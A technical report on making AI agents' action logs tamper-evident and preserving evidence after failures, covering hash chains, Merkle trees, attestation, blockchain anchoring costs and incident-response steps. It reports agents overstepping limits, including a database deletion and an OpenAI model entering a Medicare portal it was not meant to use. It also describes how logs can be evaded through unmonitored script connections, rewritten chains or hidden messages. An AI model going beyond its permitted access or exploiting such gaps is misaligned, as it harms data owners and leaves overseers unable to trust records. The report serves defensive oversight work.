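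Carefully reading the harness's records was a poor substitute for having a second record. One AI model given only the harness's records flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the clean ones. Groups of three human readers, voting by majority, caught 37% of the altered records.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the log at all, from fidelity, whether enough fields survive to reconstruct it. Sharif's format keeps only a hash of the command, so it would give the reset script coverage but little fidelity.

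### HANSARD's witnesses and readiness profile

HANSARD, a blueprint by Sardianos and colleagues, is designed to make some omissions visible. They have not built it, so there are no measurements of how well it works.

The design captures events at five points: when an agent calls a model, calls a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory, or delegates work. The authors argue that an agent can't act without passing through these points. This is convincing for model calls, since an agent can't choose an action without its model, but less so for tool calls, because a script the agent has started can keep acting without another call.

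A separate component, called a witness, records each point. Witnesses are not agents and don't follow instructions in the text they record, so an instruction on a web page to stop logging has no effect on them. They keep their signing keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor designed to keep out other software on the machine. They also label each piece of context with its source as it arrives, and the agent can't change the label. If an agent later saves text from an untrusted web page to memory without a recorded check, the system can raise an alarm immediately.

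Before the agents start work, the organisation deploying them seals and publishes a readiness profile. This signed statement lists the channels the witnesses monitor and the known channels they don't. It also specifies which replay inputs the system will keep, how long it will keep records, and what triggers an alarm. An investigator can then tell evidence that has gone missing from evidence nobody promised to collect. The profile also limits how strong a conclusion the investigator may draw.

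For the agent in the database example, a profile might state that witnesses record all tool calls but not connections opened by scripts. After the deletion, the lack of a record for the script's connection would be a known limitation, but a missing entry for the `run_script` call would need an explanation. However, the profile will omit any unmonitored channel that the deployer didn't think of.

### Entries 41, 42 and 44

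Each witness numbers the entries on its channel in order. If the tool-call channel delivers entries 41, 42 and 44, the system can detect that 43 is missing as soon as 44 arrives, and raise an alarm while the agents are still running.

The gap at entry 43 doesn't show what the entry contained, or whether it was lost to a network fault or deliberately deleted. The operator has to check other records. The model-call channel may contain the command the model proposed, and the database server may have logged a change at about that time.

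Suppose instead that all four entries arrive, but the action recorded in entry 42 started a script that opened its own connection to the database and deleted a table. No witness monitors that connection, so the deletion advances no counter. The channel shows 41, 42, 43 and 44, with nothing missing. Sardianos and colleagues call the guarantee "channel-relative" because it covers only omissions on monitored channels.

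Even on a monitored channel, the loss of the last entry can go unnoticed because it leaves no gap in the numbering. HANSARD reduces this risk by having its witnesses continuously publish hashes of their logs, so a shortened log would not match the latest hash. A dishonest witness could also skip an event before numbering it, and only a record kept by someone else would reveal the omission.

### Attesting to the recorder's software

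An outsider who receives a signed record still needs a way to find out what software produced it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) combines an IETF architecture for remote attestation with an "action evidence package", a signed record of an agent's action, its authorisation and its outcome. The scheme relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements of a machine's software and signs them with its own key.

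1. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash *m* to the TPM. The TPM updates a register by hashing its old value together with the new measurement: *r*<sub>new</sub> = H(*r*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *m*). The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. The operator can include the AI model's file in these measurements.
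2. The party checking the machine sends a nonce, a fresh random value that prevents anyone from presenting an old answer as a new one.
3. The agent's software hashes the recorded outcome, combines the hash with the nonce, and passes the result to the TPM.
4. The TPM signs a statement, known as a quote, that contains this result and reflects the register values.
5. A verifier, who should be independent of the operator, checks the signature and the nonce and compares the registers with the values expected for the approved software. The hardware manufacturer vouches for the TPM's key.
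6. An investigator or customer reads the verifier's result and decides whether to rely on the record.

Sokolov gives the result one of three labels: Attested if the measurements match, Contested if they don't, and Expired if the evidence is out of date. In a small test, the scheme produced all three labels as intended and rejected a forged outcome presented with a genuine quote. But the test used a simplified verifier, a software emulator instead of a real TPM, and an invented value instead of a real model's hash. It shows that the steps work together but doesn't establish whether the scheme would withstand an attack on real hardware.

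An Attested result ties a particular outcome record to a machine whose measured software was as expected. It doesn't show that the action was authorised or that the recorded outcome is true. It also depends on trusting the hardware manufacturer and the verifier, and Sokolov acknowledges that attestation moves trust rather than removing the need for it.

A genuine recorder can still receive false input. If a reset script deletes rows but the harness reports that it deleted none, an approved recorder on an approved machine will hash and sign the false report, and every check will pass.

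Dai and colleagues tested a closely related problem. In 14 runs, they changed the output of any failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record. Their log of model traffic contained the same false result, because that was what the model had received. But they also logged the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded, directly from the test process. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. Attestation could not have replaced this direct measurement of the test process.

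### Delay, unlisted channels and shared infrastructure

The measured delays from recording are small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues adds a median of about 48 microseconds per event, or roughly 5 milliseconds over a run of 100 events. Monitoring the operating system slows agents more. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% over three coding tasks, and Cui and colleagues measured between 0.2% and 3.5%. None of these figures covers HANSARD's five witnesses running together, and Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether their design's overhead is acceptable at production scale.

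Storage is a more noticeable burden. Dai and colleagues' outside ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, and as they actually stored it, it took up 2.78 times as much. At those ratios, an operator with 120 GB of records would need another 130 to 334 GB.

Heavy load can also cause gaps in the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that research has focused on making logs impossible to alter, and asks instead whether they stay complete and fast under real load. When NovaFabric can't record an event, by default it lets the agent continue and counts the missing event. Mandato's gateway instead blocks actions when its checks fail. It seems sensible to choose according to the action, so that an agent can't delete a database without a record but can probably still read a file.

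Unlisted channels are harder to deal with because operators can't monitor a route they don't know exists, but they can reduce the number of routes. Dai and colleagues confined each of their 84 later runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. For every class of consequential action, Zhao recommends naming a "second writer", a system outside the agent's control that keeps its own record. This could be the mail gateway for emails and the database server for deletions. The second record would reveal an action even if the agent found a new route to it. Neither measure would reveal a coded message hidden in an ordinary email, because the email would look normal in both records.

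The agent and recorder may also share a machine or an administrator, and then one compromised account can defeat both. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports this weakness in its screening system for agents that design genomes. A single administrator controls both the log and the software that verifies it, so anyone with that access could rewrite the log and recompute its hash chain without detection. At a minimum, the recorder needs its own account and storage, with no write access for the agent. Security standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already include separation of duties and protection of audit information.

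Separate accounts don't protect against an operator who controls all of them. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can defeat a dishonest recorder within a single organisation. A design can at most make that organisation's record conflict with somebody else's. In the database example, the other record could be the hosting company's log of the five dropped tables.

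## Sealing the record so that changes can be detected

An investigator who opens the record of the deleted database needs to know whether anyone has changed that record since the agent ran. Bindschaedler and colleagues built their seal in layers from standard cryptographic parts. Each layer exposes tampering that the layers below it do not. Four events from the example show how this works.

### Turning an event into bytes

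A hash function works on bytes, and software can write the same event as bytes in many ways. One program might put the tool name before the timestamp and another after it. The hashes would then differ, and a verifier would report tampering where nobody had changed anything. A recorder therefore needs canonical serialisation, a rule that turns each event into exactly one sequence of bytes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use CBOR, a compact binary format, in a deterministic form that fixes the order of fields and the encoding of numbers. Sharif uses JSON, the text format that most web software uses, and requires RFC 8785, a published set of rules that allows only one way to write the same data. He forbids any other scheme because two recorders with different rules would compute different hashes for the same record. Either set of rules works if everyone who writes or checks the log follows it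 exactly.

The recorder applies this rule to the short event record, which contains a hash of the payload. If someone edits the command stored in a payload, the payload's hash no longer matches the one in the event record. If they also update the hash in the event record to match, the hash chain is meant to expose that change.

### A hash chain over four events

In the hash chain, event *i* stores H(*e*<sub>i−1</sub>), where *e*<sub>i−1</sub> is the serialised record of the previous event. The hash values below are invented.

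| Event | Action | Stored hash of the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open `config/app.env` | None |
| 2 | Query `customers`, 0 rows returned | H(*e*<sub>1</sub>) = `a30c…94d2` |
| 3 | Read `docs/setup.md` | H(*e*<sub>2</sub>) = `7be1…03fa` |
| 4 | Run `scripts/reset_db.sh` | H(*e*<sub>3</sub>) = `52fa…118d` |

Suppose someone alters event 2 so that the query appears to have returned 8,311 rows, making it look as if the agent saw the customer data and deleted it anyway. A verifier hashes the altered event 2 and gets `d914…6b70`, but event 3 still contains `7be1…03fa`, so the check fails there. The other checks pass because event 2 still contains the right hash of event 1, and event 4 the right hash of event 3. The mismatch shows that somebody changed either event 2 or the hash stored in event 3, but the chain alone can't show which.

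Deleting event 2 causes a similar failure, because event 3 would then follow event 1 and contain the wrong hash. Swapping two events also breaks at least one link.

An edit to event 4, the deletion itself, would go unnoticed because no later event contains its hash. Someone could change the database address from the live one to a test one, and every check would still pass. Event 4 is protected as soon as the agent makes another call, but an agent that crashes, or that somebody stops in alarm, may leave the most damaging action unprotected at the end of the log.

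### Merkle trees and short proofs

A Merkle tree reduces a whole batch of events to one hash, called the root. The recorder hashes each event to get the leaves *L*<sub>1</sub> to *L*<sub>4</sub>, then joins neighbouring hashes end to end (written ‖) and hashes each pair:

- *N*<sub>12</sub> = H(*L*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *L*<sub>2</sub>)
- *N*<sub>34</sub> = H(*L*<sub>3</sub> ‖ *L*<sub>4</sub>)
- *M* = H(*N*<sub>12</sub> ‖ *N*<sub>34</sub>)

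Changing event 4 changes *L*<sub>4</sub>, *N*<sub>34</sub> and *M*, so anyone who kept the original root can detect the edit that the chain missed.

The tree also lets an operator prove that one event belongs to the batch without handing over the others. To check event 2, an investigator needs the event record and two hashes, *L*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>34</sub>. She computes *L*<sub>2</sub> from the record, combines it with *L*<sub>1</sub> to get *N*<sub>12</sub>, combines that with *N*<sub>34</sub>, and compares the result with the root.

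The number of hashes in a proof grows with the number of levels in the tree, so a proof for one event in a batch of *n* needs about log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes, rounded up. For 100 events, that is 7 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 224 bytes. With only a chain, the investigator would need every record from event 2 to the end of the batch to link it to the latest hash. At the prototype's 512 bytes per event, the 98 later records come to about 50 KB, and they would show her 98 actions that may be unrelated to her inquiry.

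### The duplicated last leaf

Three hashes can't be paired evenly, so the implementation by Bindschaedler and colleagues duplicates the last leaf whenever the number of events isn't a power of two. Bitcoin pads its trees in much the same way, and *CVE-2012-2459 (block merkle calculation exploit)* (2012), a message to the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, disclosed that this makes roots ambiguous. For example, the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] have the same root.

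The flight recorder has the same ambiguity. If the agent had stopped after event 3, the root would be H(*N*<sub>12</sub> ‖ H(*L*<sub>3</sub> ‖ *L*<sub>3</sub>)), which is also the root of a batch in which event 3 appears twice. The usual batch of 100 events has this problem too, because 100 is not a power of two.

Duplication does limited damage because it can make one event look like two but can't hide or alter an event. The copy would have the wrong sequence number and previous hash, so a verifier who checks those would reject it. A verifier who checks only Merkle proofs could count one recorded deletion as two.

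The simplest fix is to include the event count in the value the recorder hashes at the end of each batch. Another option is to use a tree that handles odd numbers without copying anything. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*, newer parts of Bitcoin's rules treat unbalanced trees differently. Bitcoin's older trees still depend on a check for duplicates, and the page lists a 2026 formal verification of that check.

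### Linking, signing and anchoring the batches

A Merkle root protects only its own batch, so someone could remove a whole batch along with its root. Bindschaedler and colleagues prevent this by chaining the roots. For batch *t*, with Merkle root *M*<sub>t</sub>, the recorder computes

*R*<sub>t</sub> = H(*M*<sub>t</sub> ‖ *R*<sub>t−1</sub>)

and uses 32 zero bytes in place of the missing predecessor for the first batch. If someone removes batch 5, the verifier tries to compute *R*<sub>6</sub> from *M*<sub>6</sub> and *R*<sub>4</sub>, and the result doesn't match. Each batch root also commits to every earlier batch, so a single recent root is enough to fix the whole history before it.

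The recorder can then sign the batch root, which ties it to a key. Sharif instead offers the option of signing every record. The hash in the next record covers that signature, so removing it breaks the chain. Signing once per batch takes less computation, but an event has no signature until its batch closes.

Finally, the recorder sends the batch root to a party or system that the operator cannot alter. This copy, called the anchor, reveals nothing about the events because it is only a 32-byte hash.

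NovaFabric, an open-source recorder by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, combines a signature, a timestamp from an outside authority and an entry in an append-only Merkle log, and it keeps what each proves separate. A signature shows which key signed the record, and a timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain time. The verifier can report a record as intact but not trusted, which would apply to a file signed with a key that nobody can identify.

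Recent repairs to NovaFabric show how easily a seal can cover less than its designer intended. The seal now covers the record's file names as well as the files' contents, and a timestamp counts only if it passes verification. If a seal ignored names, someone could swap the labels on the full and shortened versions of a tool result undetected, and the investigator would draw the wrong conclusion about what the model had read.

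### Rewriting an unanchored log

A plain hash chain or Merkle tree contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can change event 2, store its new hash in event 3, update every later event in the same way, and rebuild the tree. Every check will then pass. The prototype takes about 48 microseconds to record an event, so recomputing a log of 10,000 events at the same speed would take about half a second.

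A signature doesn't protect the log against the operator, who has the signing key. An intruder who controls the recorder's machine may well have the key too. To detect a rewritten log, a verifier needs something the rewriter can't reproduce, such as a key that no longer exists on the machine or a hash that someone else holds.

### Keys that the recorder erases

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, showed how to use keys that no longer exist. They published a journal version a year later as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Their scheme has a logging machine, which an intruder may take over, and a trusted machine, which is in contact with it only now and then. The two share a secret starting key, *A*<sub>1</sub>. For each event *j*, the logging machine does the following:

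1. It adds the event to a hash chain, which gives a new chain value *Y*<sub>j</sub>.
2. It computes a tag *Z*<sub>j</sub> = MAC(*A*<sub>j</sub>, *Y*<sub>j</sub>). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can produce.
3. It computes the next key, *A*<sub>j+1</sub> = H(*A*<sub>j</sub>), and permanently erases *A*<sub>j</sub>.

An intruder who arrives after event 4 finds only *A*<sub>5</sub>. If he alters event 2, the chain values for events 2, 3 and 4 all change, and he needs *A*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>3</sub> and *A*<sub>4</sub> to compute matching tags, which he can't get because nobody can run the hash function backwards. The trusted machine kept *A*<sub>1</sub>, so it can compute every later key and find the forgery. The one small gap is that an intruder who arrives before *A*<sub>4</sub> has been erased can still change event 4.

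The scheme also reveals when a whole log has been deleted, because the logging machine registers each log with the trusted machine at the start. When a log is complete, the logging machine writes a final entry and erases the last key. After that, nobody can cut the log short and forge an earlier ending.

Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. Someone who takes over the machine and gets its current key still can't alter earlier entries undetected. The idea also appears in Bellare and Yee's *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001), whose first version dates from 1998. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008) credits Bellare and Yee with first defining the property for audit logs.

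Ma and Tsudik also found two weaknesses in the scheme by Schneier and Kelsey. The first is truncation, in which an intruder deletes the latest events from a log that is still open. If he deletes event 4, the remaining three events still have valid tags. He can't write a replacement because he doesn't have *A*<sub>4</sub>, so the log stops growing. But the log of an idle agent also stops growing, and the trusted machine can't tell a truncated log from an idle one unless it knows how many events to expect.

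The other weakness affects anyone who reads the log before the trusted machine has received the full copy. This reader checks the hash chain herself and asks the trusted machine to check only the most recent tag. An intruder can therefore alter old events, recompute the chain values and leave the old tags unchanged. He then uses the key he found to add a new event with a valid tag. The reader accepts the log, and the trusted machine detects the forgery only when it checks the old tags one by one.

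To fix both problems, Ma and Tsudik combine every tag into a single running tag and erase the individual ones. Nobody can then remove an event's contribution from the combined tag. Checking one event now requires checking all of them, but Ma and Tsudik also describe an extension that keeps the individual tags safely.

Evolving keys protect the log from an intruder, but not from whoever holds the starting key. An operator that runs both the agent and the trusted machine can compute every key and rewrite any event. The scheme protects customers from a dishonest operator only if someone else runs the trusted machine.

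Evolving keys can't guarantee that entries written after a takeover are true either. Schneier and Kelsey point out that the machine will then log whatever the intruder wants. An anchor on a false entry proves only that the entry existed by a certain time.

Cryptography also can't stop an intruder from destroying a log. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing this takes hardware that can't overwrite what it has written, such as a write-once disc or paper, and recall that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer to do this. They also say their scheme is worthwhile only where the logging machine has no fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, since otherwise it could send each entry there at once. Most agents today have such a connection, and their event records are small enough to send. For many operators, the best first step is probably to send a copy of each record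 promptly to an outside custodian, which protects against deletion as well as alteration.

### Logs that auditors can check as they grow

Forward integrity relies on the assumption that the machine logged correctly until someone took it over. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, instead assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the start, as a customer who doubts an operator would.

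In their design, the log keeper signs and publishes a new root after every event. Auditors collect these roots and can demand two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that a particular event is in the log, much like the Merkle proof for event 2. An incremental proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one.

Suppose an auditor has the roots computed after event 3 and after event 4. The log keeper sends her three hashes: *N*<sub>12</sub>, *L*<sub>3</sub> and *L*<sub>4</sub>. She computes the older root with a fixed marker in the empty fourth place, then replaces the marker with *L*<sub>4</sub> and computes the newer one. If both match the roots she has, nobody changed events 1 to 3 in between, and she didn't need to see those events to check. Using a fixed marker for empty places also avoids the ambiguity of duplicated leaves.

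These proofs stay small in very large logs. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a membership proof of 3 KB, whereas a hash chain might need 800 MB. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core. An operator that logs 100,000 events a day averages just over one per second, so speed isn't an obstacle.

The log keeper can also use the tree to prove that it deleted only what an agreed rule allowed. This would suit an operator who wants to delete uneventful runs after six months but has to show that it deleted no run involving a payment.

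Detecting changes depends on someone auditing the log. If the log keeper knows that nobody will check a particular event, it can alter that event without being caught. The design needs at least one incorruptible auditor, and the auditors have to compare roots, since a dishonest log keeper might show each of them a different history. Publishing roots therefore gains an operator very little if no customer, insurer or regulator ever collects them.

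### What the tamper tests covered

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder on a synthetic log of 10,000 events in five configurations, each adding one layer to the one before. They edited, deleted or moved an event at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the very end. They also created ten forks, in which a second recorder continued the log differently from some point.

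| Tampering | Plain JSON log | Structured events | Hash chain added | Merkle tree added | Anchor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The 90% is nine positions out of ten, and the one missed was the last event in the log, as the four-event example would suggest. Both branches of a fork are internally consistent, so only a comparison with an anchored root showed which one the recorder had written first.

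The results for the chain and the tree apply to an attacker who makes one change and leaves all the later hashes as they were. If an attacker had recomputed the hashes, the chain would not have detected his change, wherever in the record he made it. The tree would also have missed it, unless the verifier had obtained the original root from somewhere he couldn't reach. The fork test comes closest to simulating this second attacker, and only the anchor worked in that test.

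The test log also ended exactly at the end of a batch, since 10,000 events make 100 batches of 100, so the tree had committed to the last event. Real logs usually stop partway through a batch. The four events in the database example would be in a batch still 96 events short, so neither the tree nor the anchor would protect the record of the deletion. A recorder could avoid this by closing the batch early whenever an agent runs a destructive command, which would require one extra anchor.

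Several other attackers were absent from the tests:

- an intruder who alters events before their batch closes
- an operator who holds back an anchor until it has finished rewriting the batch
- a thief who steals the key that submits anchors
- an operator who runs two recorders under different identities and shows each customer a different log

The paper lists delayed anchoring among its limitations and suggests that an outsider monitor whether anchors arrive on time. To guard against the last attacker, the operator would have to publish the recorder's identity before any dispute, so that customers know which anchors count.

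In the tests, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds with every layer in place, compared with 20.3 for plain JSON logging, an increase of about 27. The paper's abstract says the system "adds" about 48 microseconds, but that is the total. Recording in the binary format alone took 6 microseconds, less than plain JSON, so sealing accounts for nearly 42 of the total. In five recorded runs of a real coding agent, which produced only 38 events in total, the increase over plain logging was about 14 microseconds.

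Roughly one event in a hundred took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and the recorder had to prepare and sign the anchor. A production system could do this work in the background. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. None of this overhead is a good reason to leave a log unsealed.

### Whom each anchor requires one to trust

Every anchor depends on some party or system behaving properly. The options differ in who that is and in what can still go wrong.

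| Option | Whom a reader has to trust | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever runs the storage, and its manufacturer | An administrator gets around the device's controls or replaces it |
| Signed digest sent to the other party | The holder of the signing key | The holder signs different digests for different readers |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | The operator has two conflicting histories stamped and later shows only one |
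| Transparency log | The log's operator, and auditors who compare versions | The log's operator shows different versions to people who never compare them |
| Public blockchain | The chain's continued operation, and its resistance to rewriting | Anchors arrive late, or the operator has a second identity |

Write-once storage keeps the records themselves, whereas the other four hold only a hash. It suits internal audits, where the reader trusts the company's administrators. Crosby and Wallach caution in their slides that write-once appliances are secure only if they operate correctly.

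Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in customers' cloud accounts, uses a chain of digest files, each containing a signed hash of one period's log. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this chain is no longer convincing evidence if Amazon is a party to a dispute.

A timestamp authority receives a hash and returns a signed statement of when the hash arrived. The authority doesn't examine the log behind the hash, so it won't detect an operator submitting two versions of the log. A transparency log is a public, append-only Merkle tree like the one Crosby and Wallach described. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that identify websites.

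A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain under shared rules. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour it for disputes between organisations, because the parties needn't agree in advance on whose infrastructure to trust. This advantage is real but limited, because the reader still has to know which recorder identity is the right one and get the event and its Merkle proof from somebody. They didn't test any of the alternatives, so their finding that only the blockchain configuration allowed neutral verification comes from a comparison with logs that had no anchor.

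They recommend the blockchain only where the parties share no neutral intermediary, and say that a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler elsewhere. That seems right, because a customer and an agent company usually sign a contract, which can name a timestamp authority. A public chain makes more sense for agents from companies that have never dealt with each other and so have no such contract.

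Companies whose agents work together could also anchor each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe a "hash lattice", in which machines exchange their latest chain values and each records the other's value in its own log. If one company later rewrote its log, the other company's log would still contain the old value. This adds almost no overhead, but it fails if the two companies collude.

### What anchoring on a blockchain costs

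On Ethereum and similar blockchains, users pay for computation in units called gas. Bindschaedler and colleagues submitted 100 anchors to a test network and measured an average of 91,800 gas each. With batches of 100, a workload of 100,000 events needs 1,000 anchors. They assumed a gas price of 30 gwei (billionths of an ether) on the main Ethereum network and $2,500 per ether:

91,800 × 30 × 10<sup>−9</sup> × $2,500 ≈ $6.885 per anchor, or $6,885 for 1,000 anchors.

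A layer-2 network processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in bulk. The researchers assumed a gas price of 0.01 gwei on such a network, at which the same 1,000 anchors cost about $2.30. An operator with 100,000 events a day would pay roughly $840 a year, compared with $2.5 million on the main network. Gas prices fluctuate, and the researchers call their dollar figures illustrative, but a 3,000-fold difference is large enough to rule out the main network for most operators.

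The batch size also sets the compromise window, which is the time since the last anchor. An intruder could still rewrite events from this window unnoticed. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves a window of 100 seconds.

| Events per batch | Compromise window | Main network | Layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
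| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The paper says its $2.30 option makes windows of less than a minute practical. At the event rate it assumes, windows that short would require batches of fewer than 60 events. A batch of 50 costs $4.59, which is still very little.

Agents don't work at a steady rate, though. One that takes an action every ten seconds needs nearly 17 minutes to fill a batch of 100, and one that finishes its task after four events may never fill it. It would be safer to close a batch after a fixed number of events or a fixed time, whichever comes first. Anchoring every minute would produce 1,440 anchors a day and cost about $3.30 a day on the layer-2 network at the same assumed prices.

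Many layer-2 networks rely on a single computer, called a sequencer, to put transactions in order. If it fails or rejects an anchor, the operator can usually submit the anchor through the main network for a higher fee. In the prototype's design, agents keep working while the chain is unavailable, so the window grows until the connection returns. An operator could instead hold back only destructive commands during an outage.

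## Preserving the record after a failure

A seal can show that somebody altered a record, but it can't recover a log that a scheduled job deleted. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue says that logs begin to roll over, with new entries replacing the oldest, as soon as an incident occurs. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often gone before her team arrives. Companies have repeatedly taken three days to tell the team that they couldn't find a log or had never stored it. Her cases involve employees who use AI tools without approval, but the logs around an operator's own agents can expire too.

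### Seven steps, in order

Suppose a developer has just found that the customer table in the database example is empty. One member of the response team should write down every action the team takes from the first minute, because the responders also change the system they are trying to preserve.

1. Stop further harm. Pause the agent and block its access to the live database, along with the access of any script or second agent it started. This comes first because no record is worth another deleted table. SC Media warns that responders who haven't traced the chain of delegation may restrict the wrong identity.
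2. Suspend automatic deletion. This takes minutes, and the losses it prevents are permanent. The hold should cover event records, payloads, backups and the logs of the database and network. It should also cover encryption keys, because some systems delete data by destroying the key.
3. Capture whatever will vanish. This includes the context in the harness's memory, the agent's saved notes, its workspace and any running containers (isolated environments in which programs run). The recorder may not have copies of these, and a restart could erase them.
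4. Close the record. Let the recorder finish the events in its queue, add the hashes of everything captured in step 3, stop all writes, and lodge the hash of the final seal outside the company. In the example, this also protects event 4, the deletion. The response team's later notes go in a new log.
5. Copy and verify. Make at least two copies, check them against the final seal and the earlier anchors, and work only on a copy. Decrypt some payloads as well, since an exact copy of unreadable data is no help to an investigator.
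6. Start a chain of custody. Each copy needs a documented history from the moment it exists, or an opponent can later suggest that somebody swapped it.
7. Ask others to preserve their logs. The model provider, the hosting company and the owners of affected systems all have records that the operator can't put on hold. The request should include times, account names and call identifiers, so that the recipient can find the right entries. If a second person is free, she should send these requests while her colleagues are still on step 2.

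Repairs should wait until the copies pass verification, because a restored database no longer shows the damage. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) likewise separates containment, which limits an incident's consequences, from structural fixes, which it leaves to a later phase.

### What pausing, killing and resetting destroy

The quickest ways to stop an agent can also destroy evidence.

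| Action | What survives | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one credential | Everything on the agent's machine | Nothing at first, but the agent keeps running and may overwrite files |
| Pause the container | Processes, memory and files | Network connections that time out and access tokens that expire |
| Kill the process | Files on disk | Context held only in memory, temporary files, and the whole container if the platform removes stopped ones |
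| Reset the workspace | Copies stored elsewhere | Scripts the agent wrote, its notes and the configuration it read |
| Roll back the database | Backups | The visible damage, and any log kept in the same database |

Pausing the agent is usually the best first step, but it doesn't stop work the agent has already sent to another machine. If a database has accepted a long deletion command, it will keep deleting while the agent is paused. Responders should therefore pause the agent and disable its database account at the same time. On Kubernetes, they may also be able to checkpoint a running container, which saves its memory and files without stopping it. The saved memory can contain passwords, so the checkpoint needs encryption.

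If an agent is still deleting tables and the pause command fails, the team should kill it, even if that destroys evidence. But the harm is often over before anyone notices. The deletion at PocketOS took about nine seconds, so killing the agent afterwards could have destroyed evidence without saving any data.

Operators have gentler options if they build them beforehand. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend that operators be able to revoke an agent's access to a single connector within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. The HANSARD blueprint by Sardianos and colleagues includes controls that can hold one action until a person signs it, or quarantine one entry in the agent's memory. It also records each intervention, so an investigator can distinguish the agent's actions from the responders'.

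Teams are most tempted to reset an agent when an attacker has planted instructions in its memory. Deleting those instructions makes the agent safer but may remove the best evidence of the attack, so the team should copy the memory first. Such losses do happen, as in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which involved a wiped message store.

### Collecting evidence and accounting for it

The established rule in forensics is to start with whatever will disappear soonest (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002, in the IETF's *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*). On an ordinary computer, that means memory and running processes, then temporary files, then disks, with archived backups last. For an agent, the context in the harness's memory comes first, followed by running containers, the workspace and the stored logs.

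SC Media lists six kinds of evidence to collect before the system changes. A good recorder should already hold most of them, but two are easy to overlook: the tools and capabilities available to the agent, and a snapshot of its configuration. The incident response can change both. An administrator who removes the agent's permissions in step 1 should first save the old ones, or nobody can later show what the agent could have reached. Effects on other systems also need prompt attention, because one changed database record can trigger automated work elsewhere.

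A chain of custody then documents the history of each item. Brezinski and Killalea say it should show who found and collected the evidence, who handled it, how they stored it, and when and how it changed hands. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 also calls for a unique identifier for each item and an explanation of any unavoidable change to it. The entries below are fictional.

| Time (UTC), 3 March 2026 | Item | Action and reason | Person | Hash |
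|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:02 | E-01, container checkpoint | Saved from the paused agent, before shutdown | A. Osei | `6f20…b914` |
| 15:20 | E-02, closed trajectory | Exported from the recorder after the final seal | A. Osei | `c3d8…40aa` |
| 15:41 | E-02, copy 1 | Transferred to outside counsel on an encrypted drive | A. Osei to L. Brandt | `c3d8…40aa` |

Matching hashes show that the trajectory didn't change between export and transfer, but not who read it on the way, which matters when the payloads contain customer data. The custody record has to identify those readers through signatures and access logs.

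### The Medicare breach and the length of a log's life

A team can preserve only what still exists when it learns of the failure. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had meant the model to use published statistics. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian government would also investigate why its own systems had failed to detect the breach.

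*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the timeline in Australian time, drawing on documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon.

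The email arrived 83 days after the access by Australian dates, or 84 days after it in accounts that date the access to 18 June. The table shows what would have remained of a log entry written during the breach under four hypothetical retention periods.

| Retention period | Entry expires | On 12 August, day 54 | On 11 September, day 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 July | Gone | Gone |
| 60 days | 18 August | 6 days left | Gone |
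| 90 days | 17 September | 36 days left | 6 days left |
| 180 days | 16 December | 126 days left | 96 days left |

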